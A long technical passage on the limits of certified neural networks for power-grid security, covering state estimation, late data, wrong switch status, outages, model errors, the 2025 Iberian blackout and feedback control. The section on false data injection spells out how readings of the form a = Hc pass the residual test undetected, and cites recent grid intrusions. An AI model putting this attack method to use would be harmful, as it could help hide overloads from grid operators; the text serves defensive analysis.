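Control-room software doesn't normally trust raw readings. In the DC approximation, state estimation assumes

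z = Hθ + e

where z is the list of readings, θ the unknown phase angles, e the measurement errors, and H a matrix that contains the topology and the reactances. The program picks the angles θ̂ that minimise the sum of ((zᵢ − (Hθ)ᵢ) / σᵢ)² over all meters, where σᵢ is the typical error of meter i. What remains, r = z − Hθ̂, is the residual. If its weighted sum of squares is too large, the program reports bad data and usually removes the most suspicious reading and starts again.

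Suppose the toy grid has a third meter that reads x₃, the flow from bus 2 to bus 3. At the usual operating point, x₃ is −0.2, because the power runs the other way. With the angle at bus 1 set to zero and all reactances equal to 1, the readings are x₁ = −θ₂, x₂ = −θ₃ and x₃ = θ₂ − θ₃. Three readings depend on two unknown angles, so one check is left over:

x₁ + x₃ − x₂ = 0

If the three readings violate this loop equation by a mismatch m, least squares corrects each reading by a third of m. When the meter errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, an alarm set at a mismatch of 0.045 goes off falsely about 1% of the time.

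At one corner of the perturbation cube with ε = 0.15, the errors on the three flows are +0.15, −0.15 and +0.15. The readings are then 0.95, 0.45 and −0.05, and they violate the loop equation by 0.45, ten times the alarm level. The estimator would correct each reading by 0.15 and recover the true flows exactly. About 78% of the points in the cube would set off the alarm, so most of the readings that a certificate for the whole cube covers are ones the software would reject anyway.

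### Errors that several meters share

The residual test works best when one meter fails on its own, and it can miss errors that share a cause. If a voltage transformer at bus 1 reads 2% high, both power flows measured there also come out 2% high, at 0.816 and 0.612. The mismatch is only 0.004, which is too small to be noticed. Similarly, a PMU with a wrong clock shifts all its angle measurements by the same amount, and clouds that arrive early make every solar forecast in the region wrong at once.

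A certificate for a box holds even when errors are correlated, since the box contains every combination of errors within its limits. But correlation affects the choice of radius. If 100 equal buses had independent forecast errors of 10%, the error in their total would be about 1%. Errors that share a cause cancel far less, so an operator who infers the error at each bus from the error in the total, or vice versa, can be badly wrong.

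### Late and missing data

A delayed reading may have been accurate when the meter took it. Suppose the load at bus 2 rises from 1.0 to 1.45, which raises the flow on line 1-2 to 1.1, above its rating. If only the reading for line 1-2 is late, the software receives 0.8, 0.75 and −0.35, and the mismatch of 0.3 raises an alarm. If all three readings are late, the software receives the old values of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2. These are consistent with each other, so they raise no alarm, and the network returns "secure" with a valid certificate while the line is overloaded.

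When a reading is missing, the software has to substitute a value, such as zero or the last known reading, which can be wrong by far more than ε. Azimian and colleagues dealt with this outside the certificate by using a statistical test to find and correct bad or missing readings before they reached the network, so their guarantee depends on that step working.

A certificate can also cover a missing reading by letting that input take any plausible value. If x₂ in the toy network can lie anywhere between 0 and its rating of 1.0, and x₁ stays within 0.15 of 0.8, the lowest score is 0.05, so the label holds even when x₂ is missing. The same check fails when x₁ is missing, because the score is zero at x₁ = 1.0. An operator could run this check for every meter in advance to learn which missing readings could change the network's label.

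### Wrong switch status

A switch's status, open or closed, enters the network as a 0 or a 1, so an error in it has size 1, the whole range of a scaled input. A ball with a radius of 0.15 does not contain such an error, and a ball with a radius of 1 would also let every other input take any value in its range.

Suppose the toy grid has such an error, with line 2-3 open but recorded as closed in the control room. With loads of 1.0 and 0.4, the meters correctly read 1.0, 0.4 and 0. The estimator, which still uses the old H, finds a mismatch of 0.6 and corrects each reading by 0.2. The result is 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, which is the point certified as "secure", although line 1-2 is really at its limit. The large mismatch raises an alarm, but an engineer could easily blame a meter. According to Kundur's lecture slides, *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, software can identify a wrong breaker status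 if there are enough redundant measurements. The toy grid has only one redundant measurement, which can reveal an error but not locate it.

The straightforward remedy is to compute a separate certificate for each possible combination of switch statuses. With 1,000 switches and at most one wrong record, there are 1,001 combinations. Certifying them all would take a little over three minutes at Su and Zhao's average of 0.196 seconds per certificate. If any number of records may be wrong, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to certify separately.

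### False data that pass the residual test

An attacker who understands the grid model can do on purpose what the delayed readings did by accident. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered a change a to the readings of the form

a = Hc

where c is any change in the phase angles. The altered readings are z + Hc = H(θ + c) + e. They are exactly what the meters would show, errors included, if the angles really were θ + c. Least squares therefore returns θ̂ + c, and the residual is

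z + Hc − H(θ̂ + c) = z − Hθ̂

which is the same as before. The test cannot detect the change however large c is. Tuning the alarm threshold doesn't help either, because the attack adds nothing to the residual.

On the toy grid, suppose the true flows are 1.1 and 0.9, with x₃ at −0.2. Line 1-2 is overloaded, and the network correctly gives a score of −0.2. An attacker lowers the readings on lines 1-2 and 1-3 by 0.3 each. This change has the form Hc, with both angles changed by 0.3, so x₃ stays the same and the loop equation still holds. Given (0.8, 0.6), the network returns "secure", certified at ε = 0.15. The certificate is valid for the altered readings because it does not depend on where they came from.

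The cube is too small in the direction of the attack and larger than necessary in the other. It would need a radius of 0.3 to contain the attack, but it would then also include mismatches of up to 0.9, about 20 times the alarm level. The toy network also can't be certified at that radius, because its label is stable only below 0.2.

More meters make the attack harder but don't rule it out. If the estimator also reads the generator's output, the attacker has to lower that reading from 2.0 to 1.4. For the AC equations, *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) gives the change in readings needed to shift the state estimate from s to s + c as h(s + c) − h(s), where h(s) is the set of readings for state s. This change depends on the grid's current state, so the attacker needs to know that too. Attacks are harder to detect on a feeder with very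 few sensors. When there are fewer independent readings than unknowns, some state generally fits any set of readings, so there is no residual to test.

Since the residual test fails, researchers have trained neural networks to recognise false data. The attacker can respond by adding a small change δ chosen to fool the detector, so that the readings become z + a + δ. Su and Zhao cite an attack that evades both conventional and neural detectors. Certified training is quite well suited to defending against δ, because δ is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. A certificate could prove that the detector still flags a given attack a for every δ within some radius. It would not help with an attack that the detector misses even without δ. The altered toy readings, for example, are identical to those of a normal day, so no detector that uses only those three numbers could tell them apart.

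### What intruders have changed

Public reports of recent intrusions show little sign of such careful falsification. On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's incident response team, they corrupted the firmware of some controllers that connect the farms to the grid operator, deleted files on other controllers and some protection relays, and gave communication devices unreachable addresses. The operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The UK and the EU later attributed the attack to Russia's security service FSB (SC Media, *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB*, 2026).

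The same day, attackers reached a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how they stopped its controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine. The operators recovered quickly enough that customers noticed nothing. The plant's staff first thought a contractor had made a mistake during maintenance. The attackers had come in through a private mobile network that carries data between a grid operator and its substations. An intruder there is worrying because measurements travel over that network, but CERT Polska describes the attackers using it to reach the plant, not to alter readings.

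The closest match to false data is in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with several other agencies, which reports that attackers manipulated the data on operators' displays. They also changed controller programs and disabled alarm and shutdown logic, so that systems could enter unsafe conditions without warning. The attackers targeted energy among other sectors, but the advisory does not specify how many of the falsified displays were in power systems.

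In Britain, hackers reportedly shut down a power plant for four days in July 2026. The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reports that the government called the plant a small generator and said the wider system was never at risk. SecurityWeek (2026) notes that official bodies have released almost no information, so the case provides no evidence about what attackers change.

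Hardly any of this resembles a small change to a network's inputs. In Poland, a network that relied on readings from the farms would have lost data from about 30 sites at once. In the American cases, a certificate for the network would not have helped, because the attackers altered the controllers that act on decisions. Consistent false data could still be a practical threat that known incidents underrepresent, because a successful falsification is designed to go unnoticed, whereas a stopped turbine gets noticed and investigated.

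### Sets shaped by physics and by access

One response is to replace the box with a set that contains only readings the grid could produce. The two-stage method of Lu and colleagues, described earlier, does this by including physical constraints. Azimian and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhang, Sun, Deng and colleagues that evaluated the robustness of security assessment under physical constraints. That study used support vector classification, which is older and simpler than neural networks.

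The gain can be large even on a tiny example. Suppose the toy network took the flow on line 2-3 from its own meter:

s = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(−x₃)

For consistent readings, this equals the original score. But over the cube with ε = 0.15, the lowest score is −0.05, at the readings 0.95, 0.75 and −0.35, so the verifier correctly does not issue the certificate. Those readings break the loop equation by 0.15. If the verifier is restricted to readings that satisfy the equation, the minimum is 0.1, as for the original network. If it also allows mismatches up to the alarm level of 0.045, the minimum is still positive, at 0.055.

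Such a certificate holds only if the system rejects inconsistent readings before the network uses them, so the residual test and its exact threshold become part of the proof. An alternative is to feed the network the estimator's output instead of raw readings. Least squares reduces the typical error in x₁ but can increase the worst-case error. With errors of +0.15, +0.15 and −0.15, the estimate of x₁ is off by 0.2, which brings the score down to zero. The residual test would also reject these readings, and when readings pass the test, the estimate is off by at most 0.165.

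Physical constraints do not rule out the attack a = Hc, because the altered readings are physically possible. The input set therefore has to describe the changes an attacker can make. If the toy grid's operator wants the label to be right even when someone lowers both readings by up to 0.3, the network may return "secure" only when both are below 0.7. The operator would then have to treat every line as if it could carry only 70% of its rating. No training method avoids this restriction, since under such an attack an overloaded state can produce the same readings as a secure one.

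Protecting only some of the meters is cheaper. If the attacker cannot change the meter on line 1-2, an overload on that line always shows, but changing x₂ and x₃ together can still hide one on line 1-3. If two of the three meters are protected, any change to the third breaks the loop equation. In general, when the protected meters are enough to determine all the angles, c must be zero, so no hidden attack of this form is possible.

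Deciding which meters are safe is harder than the algebra. A realistic input set should group meters by shared passwords, equipment and networks, because one attacker may reach many sites at once. CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords at several sites, and the Polish attackers struck 30 sites in a day. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance telling utilities to plan for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their control networks. Utilities should also be able to run for weeks or months cut off from outside connections, according to a commentary on the guidance by JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense in POWER magazine (2026). A neural network that needs a vendor's weather forecast would have to do without it for that long.

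Operators can also make the attacker's knowledge out of date by using devices that change a line's reactance. This is called a moving target defence. If the operator raised the reactance of line 1-3 by 20% and the attacker, still using the old H, lowered both readings by 0.3, the mismatch would be 0.06, slightly above the alarm level. With a 10% increase, the mismatch would be 0.03, too small to trigger the alarm.

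### Linear constraints in the verifier

To certify a set of inputs constrained by physics, a verifier has to handle equations that link several inputs. In the three-meter network, the score over the whole cube is 2 − x₁ − x₂ + x₃. Consistent readings satisfy x₁ + x₃ − x₂ = 0, so subtracting the left side from the score gives 2 − 2x₁, whose minimum is 0.1. Verifiers use the same technique, with a multiplier β, when they split on a neuron.

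*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) builds constraints of this kind into bound propagation. It takes them from the linear bounds that the verifier already computes on the neurons, and uses them to discard parts of the input set. One version uses the constraints directly to tighten the bounds. A faster, looser version shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every permitted point. On the toy cube, the looser version would not shrink the box at all, because consistent readings touch all six faces, whereas using the loop equation directly closes the whole gap. The method is meant to speed up general network verification, and applying it to the equations of a grid would be a natural next step.

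Ladner and colleagues report that, until recently, VNN-COMP's specification language also could not express properties with linear arithmetic constraints, such as the loop equation. The 2026 version fixes this too, and every benchmark in the competition's regular track is now available in it. Some tools still fell back on the old version when given constructs they did not support.

### Certificates against altered training data

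An attacker might change the training data instead of the readings. Cullen and colleagues list backdoors, which make a network misbehave when it receives a chosen signal, among the attacks that ordinary certificates do not cover. A certificate for a trained network applies to its final weights, whether or not someone altered the data that produced them.

Abstract Gradient Training, introduced by Sosnin and colleagues, extends the bounds to the training process. It tracks an interval for each weight instead of a single value. At each step, it uses mostly IBP or CROWN to bound the gradient that the data could produce if an attacker had altered up to a given number of examples, then widens the weight intervals to match. Suppose training uses 100 examples, limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and has a learning rate of 0.1. One altered example can then change the average gradient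 by at most 0.02 and a weight by at most 0.002 per step. Over 50 steps, this adds up to 0.1, and somewhat more in practice because the shifted weights also change the other examples' gradients.

The result is a family of networks that includes every network the attacker could have produced. A verifier can then check whether a decision holds for the whole family. If each of the toy network's four first-layer weights could be off by up to 0.05, then z₁ and z₂ could each shift by up to 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.07. The score at the usual operating point would still be at least 0.26, so the label would stay "secure".

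*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) used the method to bound how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational approaches, on problems ranging from toy datasets to the final classification layer of large language models. They are finite only if the weight intervals stay bounded throughout training, which the method has to verify in each case. Training only a last layer is much easier to bound than training a whole network, so these results are weak evidence about a five-layer grid classifier.

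How much a grid operator needs protection against altered training data depends on where the data come from. Most security classifiers learn from simulated cases, which an attacker could alter only by breaking into the developer's computers. The state estimator of Azimian and colleagues was trained on historical data from smart meters on customers' premises. They cleaned the data before training, but an attacker can choose values that don't stand out enough for a cleaning procedure to catch.

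## Differences between the modelled grid and the physical grid

Training data can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them, because most neural networks for power grids learn from a simulator. The simulator solves equations using values from a database, such as line reactances, switch positions and generator control settings. If one of these values is wrong, the simulator may produce wrong labels, which the network learns. A valid certificate can then guarantee a wrong answer for every input it covers.

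Model errors can also enter a proof directly. To show that an OPF proxy never overloads a line, the verifier has to calculate the flow on that line, and it does so with the model's equations. The total error in a predicted flow is then at most the sum of two gaps:

|predicted − real| ≤ |predicted − modelled| + |modelled − real|

Verification can bound the gap between the network and the model. Only measurements can reveal the gap between the model and the grid.

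Stiasny and colleagues' study of a wind power hub left much of the modelling unverified. Their simulator tracked 164 state variables and computed the lowest damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, over the loss of any one turbine. At 3%, the minimum they give as an example, each swing is about 17% smaller than the one before. They considered the simulator too complex to bound over the whole operating range, so their proofs cover only the network. The hub was still a proposal, so there was no real system to compare the simulator with. A held-out test set from the same simulator can't expose the simulator's errors, because the test labels contain them too.

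### Line parameters and ratings

A line's rating depends on the weather, because the physical limit is on the temperature of the conductor. The current heats the conductor in proportion to its square, and the air cools it roughly in proportion to the temperature difference between them. With steady wind and no sun, the rating is therefore proportional to

√(maximum conductor temperature − air temperature)

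Suppose the toy grid's ratings of 1.0 are based on a maximum conductor temperature of 75 °C and an air temperature of 35 °C. If the air reaches 43 °C, the rating falls to √(32/40) = 0.89. The certificate at ε = 0.15 covers flows of up to 0.95 on line 1-2, so it now includes overloaded states labelled "secure". At 5 °C the rating would be 1.32, and many of the network's alarms would be false.

A changed line rating is easy to handle for an OPF proxy. If a verifier has proved that the flow on line 1-2 never exceeds 1.0, a rating of 0.89 means an overload of at most 0.11, and no new proof is needed. A classifier, however, needs new labels and new training unless the rating is one of its inputs, because its weights reflect the ratings used to label its training data.

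A line's reactance hardly changes with the weather, but its value in the database may be wrong. In the toy grid with the second generator, the correct proxy sets g to 0.3 at full demand, which brings line 1-2 exactly to its rating. If the line's real reactance is 10% below the value in the model, more power takes that path and the line carries 1.034. The proof of zero violation still holds for the model.

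Small reactances need particular care. In the voltage network of Giraud and colleagues, rounding a reactance of 0.00015 up to 0.0002 would lower the calculated current by a quarter, even though the predicted voltages would stay the same. A certified line flow would then also be a quarter too low.

### What the DC approximation leaves out

Even with perfect data, DC power flow differs from the real flow. Its formula replaces the sine of the angle between two buses with the angle itself. The resulting error is usually tolerable. The formula overstates the power by about 0.5% at 10° and 4.7% at 30°.

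Reactive power can matter more. A line rating limits the current, and reactive power adds to the current without appearing in the DC equations. If line 1-2 carries 0.95 of active power and 0.4 of reactive power at nominal voltage, its loading is

√(0.95² + 0.4²) = 1.03

so the line is overloaded at a point that the toy certificate covers. If the voltage at that end is 5% low, the loading rises to 1.085. An operator can allow for some of this with lower ratings, but no margin on line flows will reveal a voltage problem.

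Tekeler and colleagues' upper bound on market surplus remains valid despite one simplification in their model, but may not despite another. They treat each time period separately and drop the limits that link one period to the next. Dropping limits cannot lower the best possible surplus, so the bound still holds for the problem with those limits. They also replace the AC equations with DC ones, which may raise or lower the best possible surplus. The bound is therefore certified only for the DC market problem, and some AC dispatch could in principle exceed it.

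### Lines out of service

When a line trips, flows can change by far more than the usual radius. If the toy grid loses line 2-3 while the loads stay the same, the readings move from (0.8, 0.6) to (1.0, 0.4). Each reading changes by 0.2, so the certificate for ε = 0.15 doesn't cover the new point. The toy network computes a score of zero and returns "insecure", which is reasonable for a line at its limit.

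Losing line 1-3 would put the whole load of 1.4 on line 1-2, so the certified answer "secure" was already false under the N-1 rule. It was false for every pair of readings in the certified square, because the total load there, x₁ + x₂, is at least 1.1. The certificate was still valid because it covered only the label for the intact grid.

The loss of line 1-2 has a worse result. The readings become (0, 1.4), and the network computes

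s = 1 − ReLU(0.4) − ReLU(−1.4) = 0.6

The network returns "secure" even though line 1-3 is at 140% of its rating. This answer can be certified for any radius below 0.3, compared with 0.2 at the normal operating point. The network's formula uses x₁ − x₂ as the flow on line 2-3, and a large flow on line 1-3 makes that term vanish. A large certified radius therefore doesn't show that the grid still matches the one in the training data.

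Many networks do not take line flows as inputs. Su and Zhao's stability classifier takes only generator outputs and loads. If a crew switches off a line and neither generation nor load changes, the network receives the same 472 numbers and returns the same label and certificate. The OPF proxies of Giraud and colleagues have the same limitation. Their proofs vary the loads but use a single admittance matrix, so the finding that the 57-bus network never predicts an overloaded line applies to one topology.

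### Tests with single outages

In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) measured how much an outage degrades learned power flow models. They tested several neural networks on the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus grids, varying loads and generation around nominal values and computing the correct line currents with a conventional solver. They trained the networks on 10,000 cases with the grid intact, then tested each on 2,000 intact cases and 2,000 cases with one random line removed.

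The table shows the mean squared error in the predicted currents, first for the intact grid and then with one line out.

| Network | 14 buses | 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| PowerFlowNet, large | 0.051 → 1.467 | 0.363 → 8.293 |
| PowerFlowNet, medium | 0.076 → 1.582 | 0.184 → 4.184 |
| PowerFlowNet, small | 0.055 → 2.358 | 0.415 → 7.249 |
| ResNet, medium | 0.089 → 1.789 | 0.594 → 4.536 |
| ResNet, small | 0.097 → 2.121 | 0.113 → 7.897 |

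With a line out, the squared errors grew by a factor of between 8 and 70, so the typical error in a current grew roughly three to eight times. This is a serious loss of accuracy. A model's accuracy on the intact grid did not predict its accuracy after an outage. For example, the small ResNet had the lowest error of all on the intact 118-bus grid and nearly the highest with a line out.

The error also depended somewhat on which line was missing. On the 118-bus grid, the large PowerFlowNet had an error of 8.5 when the missing line ended at the best-connected bus and 7.5 when it did not. Dogoulis and colleagues suggest that well-connected buses have more influence on the rest of the grid.

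Adding outages to the training data reduced the large PowerFlowNet's error from 1.467 to 0.141 when about 1% of the 14-bus training cases had a line out, and to 0.078 when 10% did. LeapNet, a design with a module that tracks topology changes, did slightly better, at 0.067. These comparisons are rough because the paper's text describes a test on single outages, while its table caption also mentions double outages.

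They also don't show that a network can handle an outage missing from its training data. The 14-bus grid has only 20 lines and transformers. If the mixed training set again had 10,000 cases, the 10% with an outage would include about 50 examples of each one, so the test cases were probably new combinations of load with familiar outages. The number of N-1 configurations grows in proportion to the number of lines, not exponentially with the size of the grid as Dogoulis and colleagues write. Training on every individual outage is therefore realistic even for large grids, though covering every combination is not.

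The study did not certify any of these networks, and its results cover designs from 2024 and earlier. The results matter for certification because a network that is accurate on the intact grid can lose that accuracy when one line is lost, even though a developer might take it as evidence that the network matches the physics.

### Equipment that behaves differently from its model

Simple equations describe power lines, but inverters, protection relays and power plant control systems behave according to settings that the grid operator may not know. The investigations of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 found large differences between what rules or plans assumed and what equipment did. These findings concern conventional models and real equipment, but the labels for a security classifier come from the same kind of model.

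ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the panel that the association of European grid operators set up, lists three major losses of generation in south-west Spain:

- 355 MW at 12:32:57,
- 727 MW at 12:33:16,
- 928 MW at 12:33:17.

About 2,000 MW of generation disconnected in 20 seconds. Each loss raised the voltage, which made further disconnections more likely. At 12:33:19 the Iberian Peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers, started but could not stop the collapse because the problem was high voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that load shedding can sometimes make high voltage worse.

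According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the grid was N-1 secure that morning in all the operators' coordination calculations. Those calculations may well have been correct, because the N-1 standard covers the loss of one element at a time, and here many plants disconnected for a shared reason. A classifier trained on N-1 labels would not account for such failures either, nor would any certificate for its output.

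Some of the differences involved voltage control. Standard power flow models let a generator hold its voltage at a chosen value by producing or absorbing reactive power. Many Spanish renewable plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power proportional to active power regardless of voltage. If such a plant absorbs 20 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) at 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 Mvar at 50 MW. A cut in its output therefore pushes the voltage up, while the standard model would show the plant holding it steady. A model can easily represent fixed power factor if its developers know which plants use it.

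Conventional plants were required to support the voltage, but some did not fully comply. ENTSO-E reports that the Spanish rules required a plant's reactive power to match its reference at least 75% of the time but did not specify how fast the plant had to respond. Even a plant that met the rule could therefore react more slowly than it would in a simulator.

Protection settings are harder to model. ENTSO-E found that many of them diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The think tank Agora Energiewende, citing the Spanish grid operator, notes that some plants disconnected while the voltage at the connection point was still in the range where they have to stay connected. A simulator based on those rules would have kept them running. EPRI describes one possible mechanism. Many renewable plants share a substation that collects their power at 220 kV and passes it to the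 400 kV grid, and rapid changes on the 400 kV side caused high voltage on the 220 kV side, where the protection acted.

On the toy grid, disconnecting the second generator at full demand raises the flow on line 1-2 from 1.0 to 1.2. An ordinary N-1 study would include that case, but it would miss a wrong relay setting shared by ten plants, because it removes plants one at a time.

Small plants add to the uncertainty. One inverter company reported that household solar units tripped as the voltage rose, and ENTSO-E could only estimate how much generation below 1 MW was lost. The loss of rooftop solar looks like a sudden rise in load to the transmission operator.

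Large electronic loads can behave similarly. Suppose half the load at bus 2 is a data centre that switches to its own backup supply when the voltage dips. The flow on line 1-2 then falls by 0.33, from 0.8 to 0.47, which is more than twice the certified radius of 0.15. A simulator that treats all loads as constant never produces this case.

Agora Energiewende (2026) reports that the investigation classed the oscillations before the blackout as converter-driven instability. This kind of instability can arise from interactions between inverters, direct-current links, batteries and, in principle, large electronic loads, even when every device is correctly set and works as designed. A simulator with a correct model of each device can still fail to reproduce the interaction if its equations are too simple or describe only slower changes.

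Accounts of the 28 April 2025 blackout disagree about its main cause. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blames the lack of voltage control that certain plants were required to provide. EPRI, a research institute that two Spanish utilities paid for its review, stresses that very few large generators with voltage control were online and that the grid relied heavily on manual switching. If plants failed to respond as required, the generator models need correcting, but if too few were running, an accurate model could have shown the danger in advance. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes many interacting factors, which is consistent with both accounts.

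### Changes after training

One open problem that Stiasny and colleagues list for machine learning in power systems is keeping a model applicable when the problem changes after training. Load growth is the simplest such change. The OPF proxies of Giraud and colleagues have guarantees for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal, so a customer whose demand grows by 5% can exceed the certified range at the evening peak. Rooftop solar can push the net load at the same bus below the range. If the load is 90% of nominal and new panels supply 40% of nominal, the net load is only 50%. A program can catch both cases by checking that every input lies within its range.

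New industries or tariffs may change which loads rise and fall together. This can make accuracy measured in tests out of date, but a global guarantee still holds if the loads stay inside the range, because its worst-case bounds cover every combination of loads there.

A range check can't detect a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. If a manufacturer updates the inverters at a wind farm, the farm may report the same output as before but disconnect at a lower voltage. The neural network's inputs all look normal, but some of its labels are now wrong.

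The physical grid can also change quickly. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, mainly of lines and shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. Each action changes the admittance matrix of an AC model, and EPRI warns that rapid switching can outpace security tools that run every 5 or 10 minutes. It also reports that one generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and was not replaced on the day.

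### Extending the proof to cover model errors

One remedy is to make uncertain parameters additional inputs to the proof. For the toy proxy at full demand, with g = 0.3 and reactances a, b and c for lines 1-2, 1-3 and 2-3, the flow on line 1-2 is

(1.8b + 1.2c) / (a + b + c)

If each reactance can be up to 10% off, the highest flow is 1.065, at a = 0.9 and b = c = 1.1. The expensive generator would have to produce 0.391 instead of 0.3 to rule out an overload. The guarantee against bad data therefore raises the cost of every full-demand dispatch, even when the data are right.

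Varying parameters also make the proof harder. Plain interval bounds treat the numerator and denominator as independent, even though the same reactances appear in both, so they combine the largest numerator with the smallest denominator and give 3.3 / 2.7 = 1.22. In the AC formulas, currents are a linear function of voltages when the admittance matrix is fixed, but if its entries can vary, each current becomes a sum of products of two varying quantities and needs the same loose relaxations as the power equations. For a classifier, developers would also have to simulate each training case with many parameter values and keep the worst label.

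A verifier can account for outages in the property it checks instead of in the network's inputs. In the DC model, the flow on a line after an outage is its old flow plus a fixed multiple of the flow on the lost line. On the toy triangle the multiple is 1 or −1, so losing line 1-3 adds its flow of 0.6 to the 0.8 on line 1-2. Tekeler and colleagues use an equivalent formula to evaluate thousands of outages in one pass. If this calculation were attached to the output of a DC proxy, a verifier could bound the overloads after each single-line outage without a new network for each one. In the wind hub network of Stiasny and colleagues, the label is the worst result over all outages, so adding outages requires more simulation but not a larger network to verify.

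Both approaches start from one base topology. When that topology changes, the operator needs a new certificate and a neural network that is accurate for the new topology. The table extends the earlier count for 1,000 switches to cases where several lines are out at once, again at 0.196 seconds per certificate.

| Lines out at once | Topologies | Time for one certificate each |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | 1,001 | 3.3 minutes |
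| at most 2 | 500,501 | 27 hours |
| at most 3 | 166,667,501 | 378 days |

A hundred processors would reduce the 27 hours to about 16 minutes. The operator also doesn't have to prepare for every pair of outages in advance. After a line fails, computing certificates for the new topology and each further single outage takes about another three minutes, and the grid runs without them until then.

Training time is the main bottleneck. The 793-bus voltage network took 28.3 hours to train with worst-case bounds, so training separate networks for 1,000 topologies would take over three years on one machine. A single network that takes the status of every line as an input avoids the need for separate networks. For any given topology, the line statuses are constants, and the verifier can treat the other inputs as usual. But training has to include enough outages for the network to be accurate on all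 of them, and its accuracy on rare combinations of outages is likely to be poor.

None of this helps with equipment whose behaviour nobody has modelled. For such equipment, an operator can only estimate the model's error and add a margin. If simulated flows have differed from measured ones by up to 3% of the rating, the proof could require every simulated flow to stay below 97% of the rating. Because the 3% comes from past days, the guarantee depends on statistics as well as proof, and it is weakest under conditions that have not occurred before.

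Replaying real disturbances in the simulator is probably the best way to find larger errors, but it depends on knowing what happened. Agora Energiewende notes that the panel that officially investigated the Iberian blackout had not fully resolved which devices interacted with which in the oscillations. An engineer trying to correct the simulator would therefore not know for certain which device models to change.

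## Certified networks in repeated control decisions

Even with a perfect grid model, a certificate for one output does not bound the effects of using a neural network to control equipment over many steps. Each action changes the grid and therefore the network's next input. A small error may shrink over the following steps or grow until the inputs leave the certified set.

### How errors grow under feedback

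Suppose a network adjusts the second generator on the toy grid every few seconds to hold the flow on line 1-2 at 0.9, a little below its rating of 1.0. If the flow is above the target by e, the intended rule raises the generator's output by K·e. Each extra unit of output lowers the flow by 2/3, so

next e = (1 − 2K/3) · e + d

where d comes from the network's own error. Suppose also that a verifier has proved that the network's output always stays within 0.015 of K·e. This keeps d between −0.01 and 0.01.

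With K = 0.15, each step multiplies the previous deviation by 0.9. Starting from zero, the deviation is at most 0.01 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), which never exceeds 0.1, so the line stays within its rating. With K = 3.075, the factor is −1.05, so the deviation changes sign at every step and can grow by 5% each time. The bound is 0.11 after nine steps, 0.33 after 20 and 2.1 after 50, so the line may already be overloaded after nine steps.

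The network has the same certificate in both cases, but the cases differ in stability, meaning whether the controller and the grid together shrink a deviation. A certificate for the network alone contains no information about stability.

Stability can also depend on timing. With K = 2 and up-to-date readings, the factor is −1/3 and deviations quickly shrink toward zero. If every reading arrives one step late, the same controller keeps correcting deviations it has already corrected. The flow then oscillates, and the swings grow by about 15% per step.

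### Reachable sets over several steps

A verifier can include the feedback by computing a reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in after a given number of steps. It starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's actions, passes both through the grid model, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem here than in a single check, because each step's bound feeds into the next. If K = 1 and d is ignored, a deviation between −0.1 and 0.1 produces an action in the same range. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges has to allow for an action that pushes the flow the wrong way, so its bound on the next deviation is 0.167. After five steps the bound is 1.29. The actual deviation is divided by three at each step and is below 0.0005 after five. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) notes that some methods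 assume the network could give its most extreme output in any state. Keeping the action as a linear formula in e avoids the problem in this example, as it did for the toy classifier.

A reachable set covers only the steps that the verifier has calculated, unless it ends up inside the starting set. With K = 0.15 and the error d included, a deviation of up to 0.1 becomes at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.1 after one step. Calculating one step therefore proves that a flow that starts in this range stays there forever. Control engineers call such a range an invariant set.

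VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark of this kind, cersyve. A network marks a set of states as safe, and the verifier has to prove that every state in the set respects the limits and that the system never leaves the set. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools decided all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The control tasks have two to six state variables.

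*Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids* (2021) applied reachable sets to microgrids, small local grids that can run on their own. It did not cover microgrids that lack any physical model, which it left to future work.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives a guarantee for unlimited time without following the system from step to step. It assigns a number to every state, somewhat like an energy, and the proof shows that this number keeps falling. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use these conditions:

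- V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else.
- For every state x in a chosen box with V(x) < ρ, the next state x′ satisfies V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x), where κ is a small positive number.
- The next state x′ also lies in the box.

Every path that starts in the region V < ρ then converges to the target, and this region is called the region of attraction.

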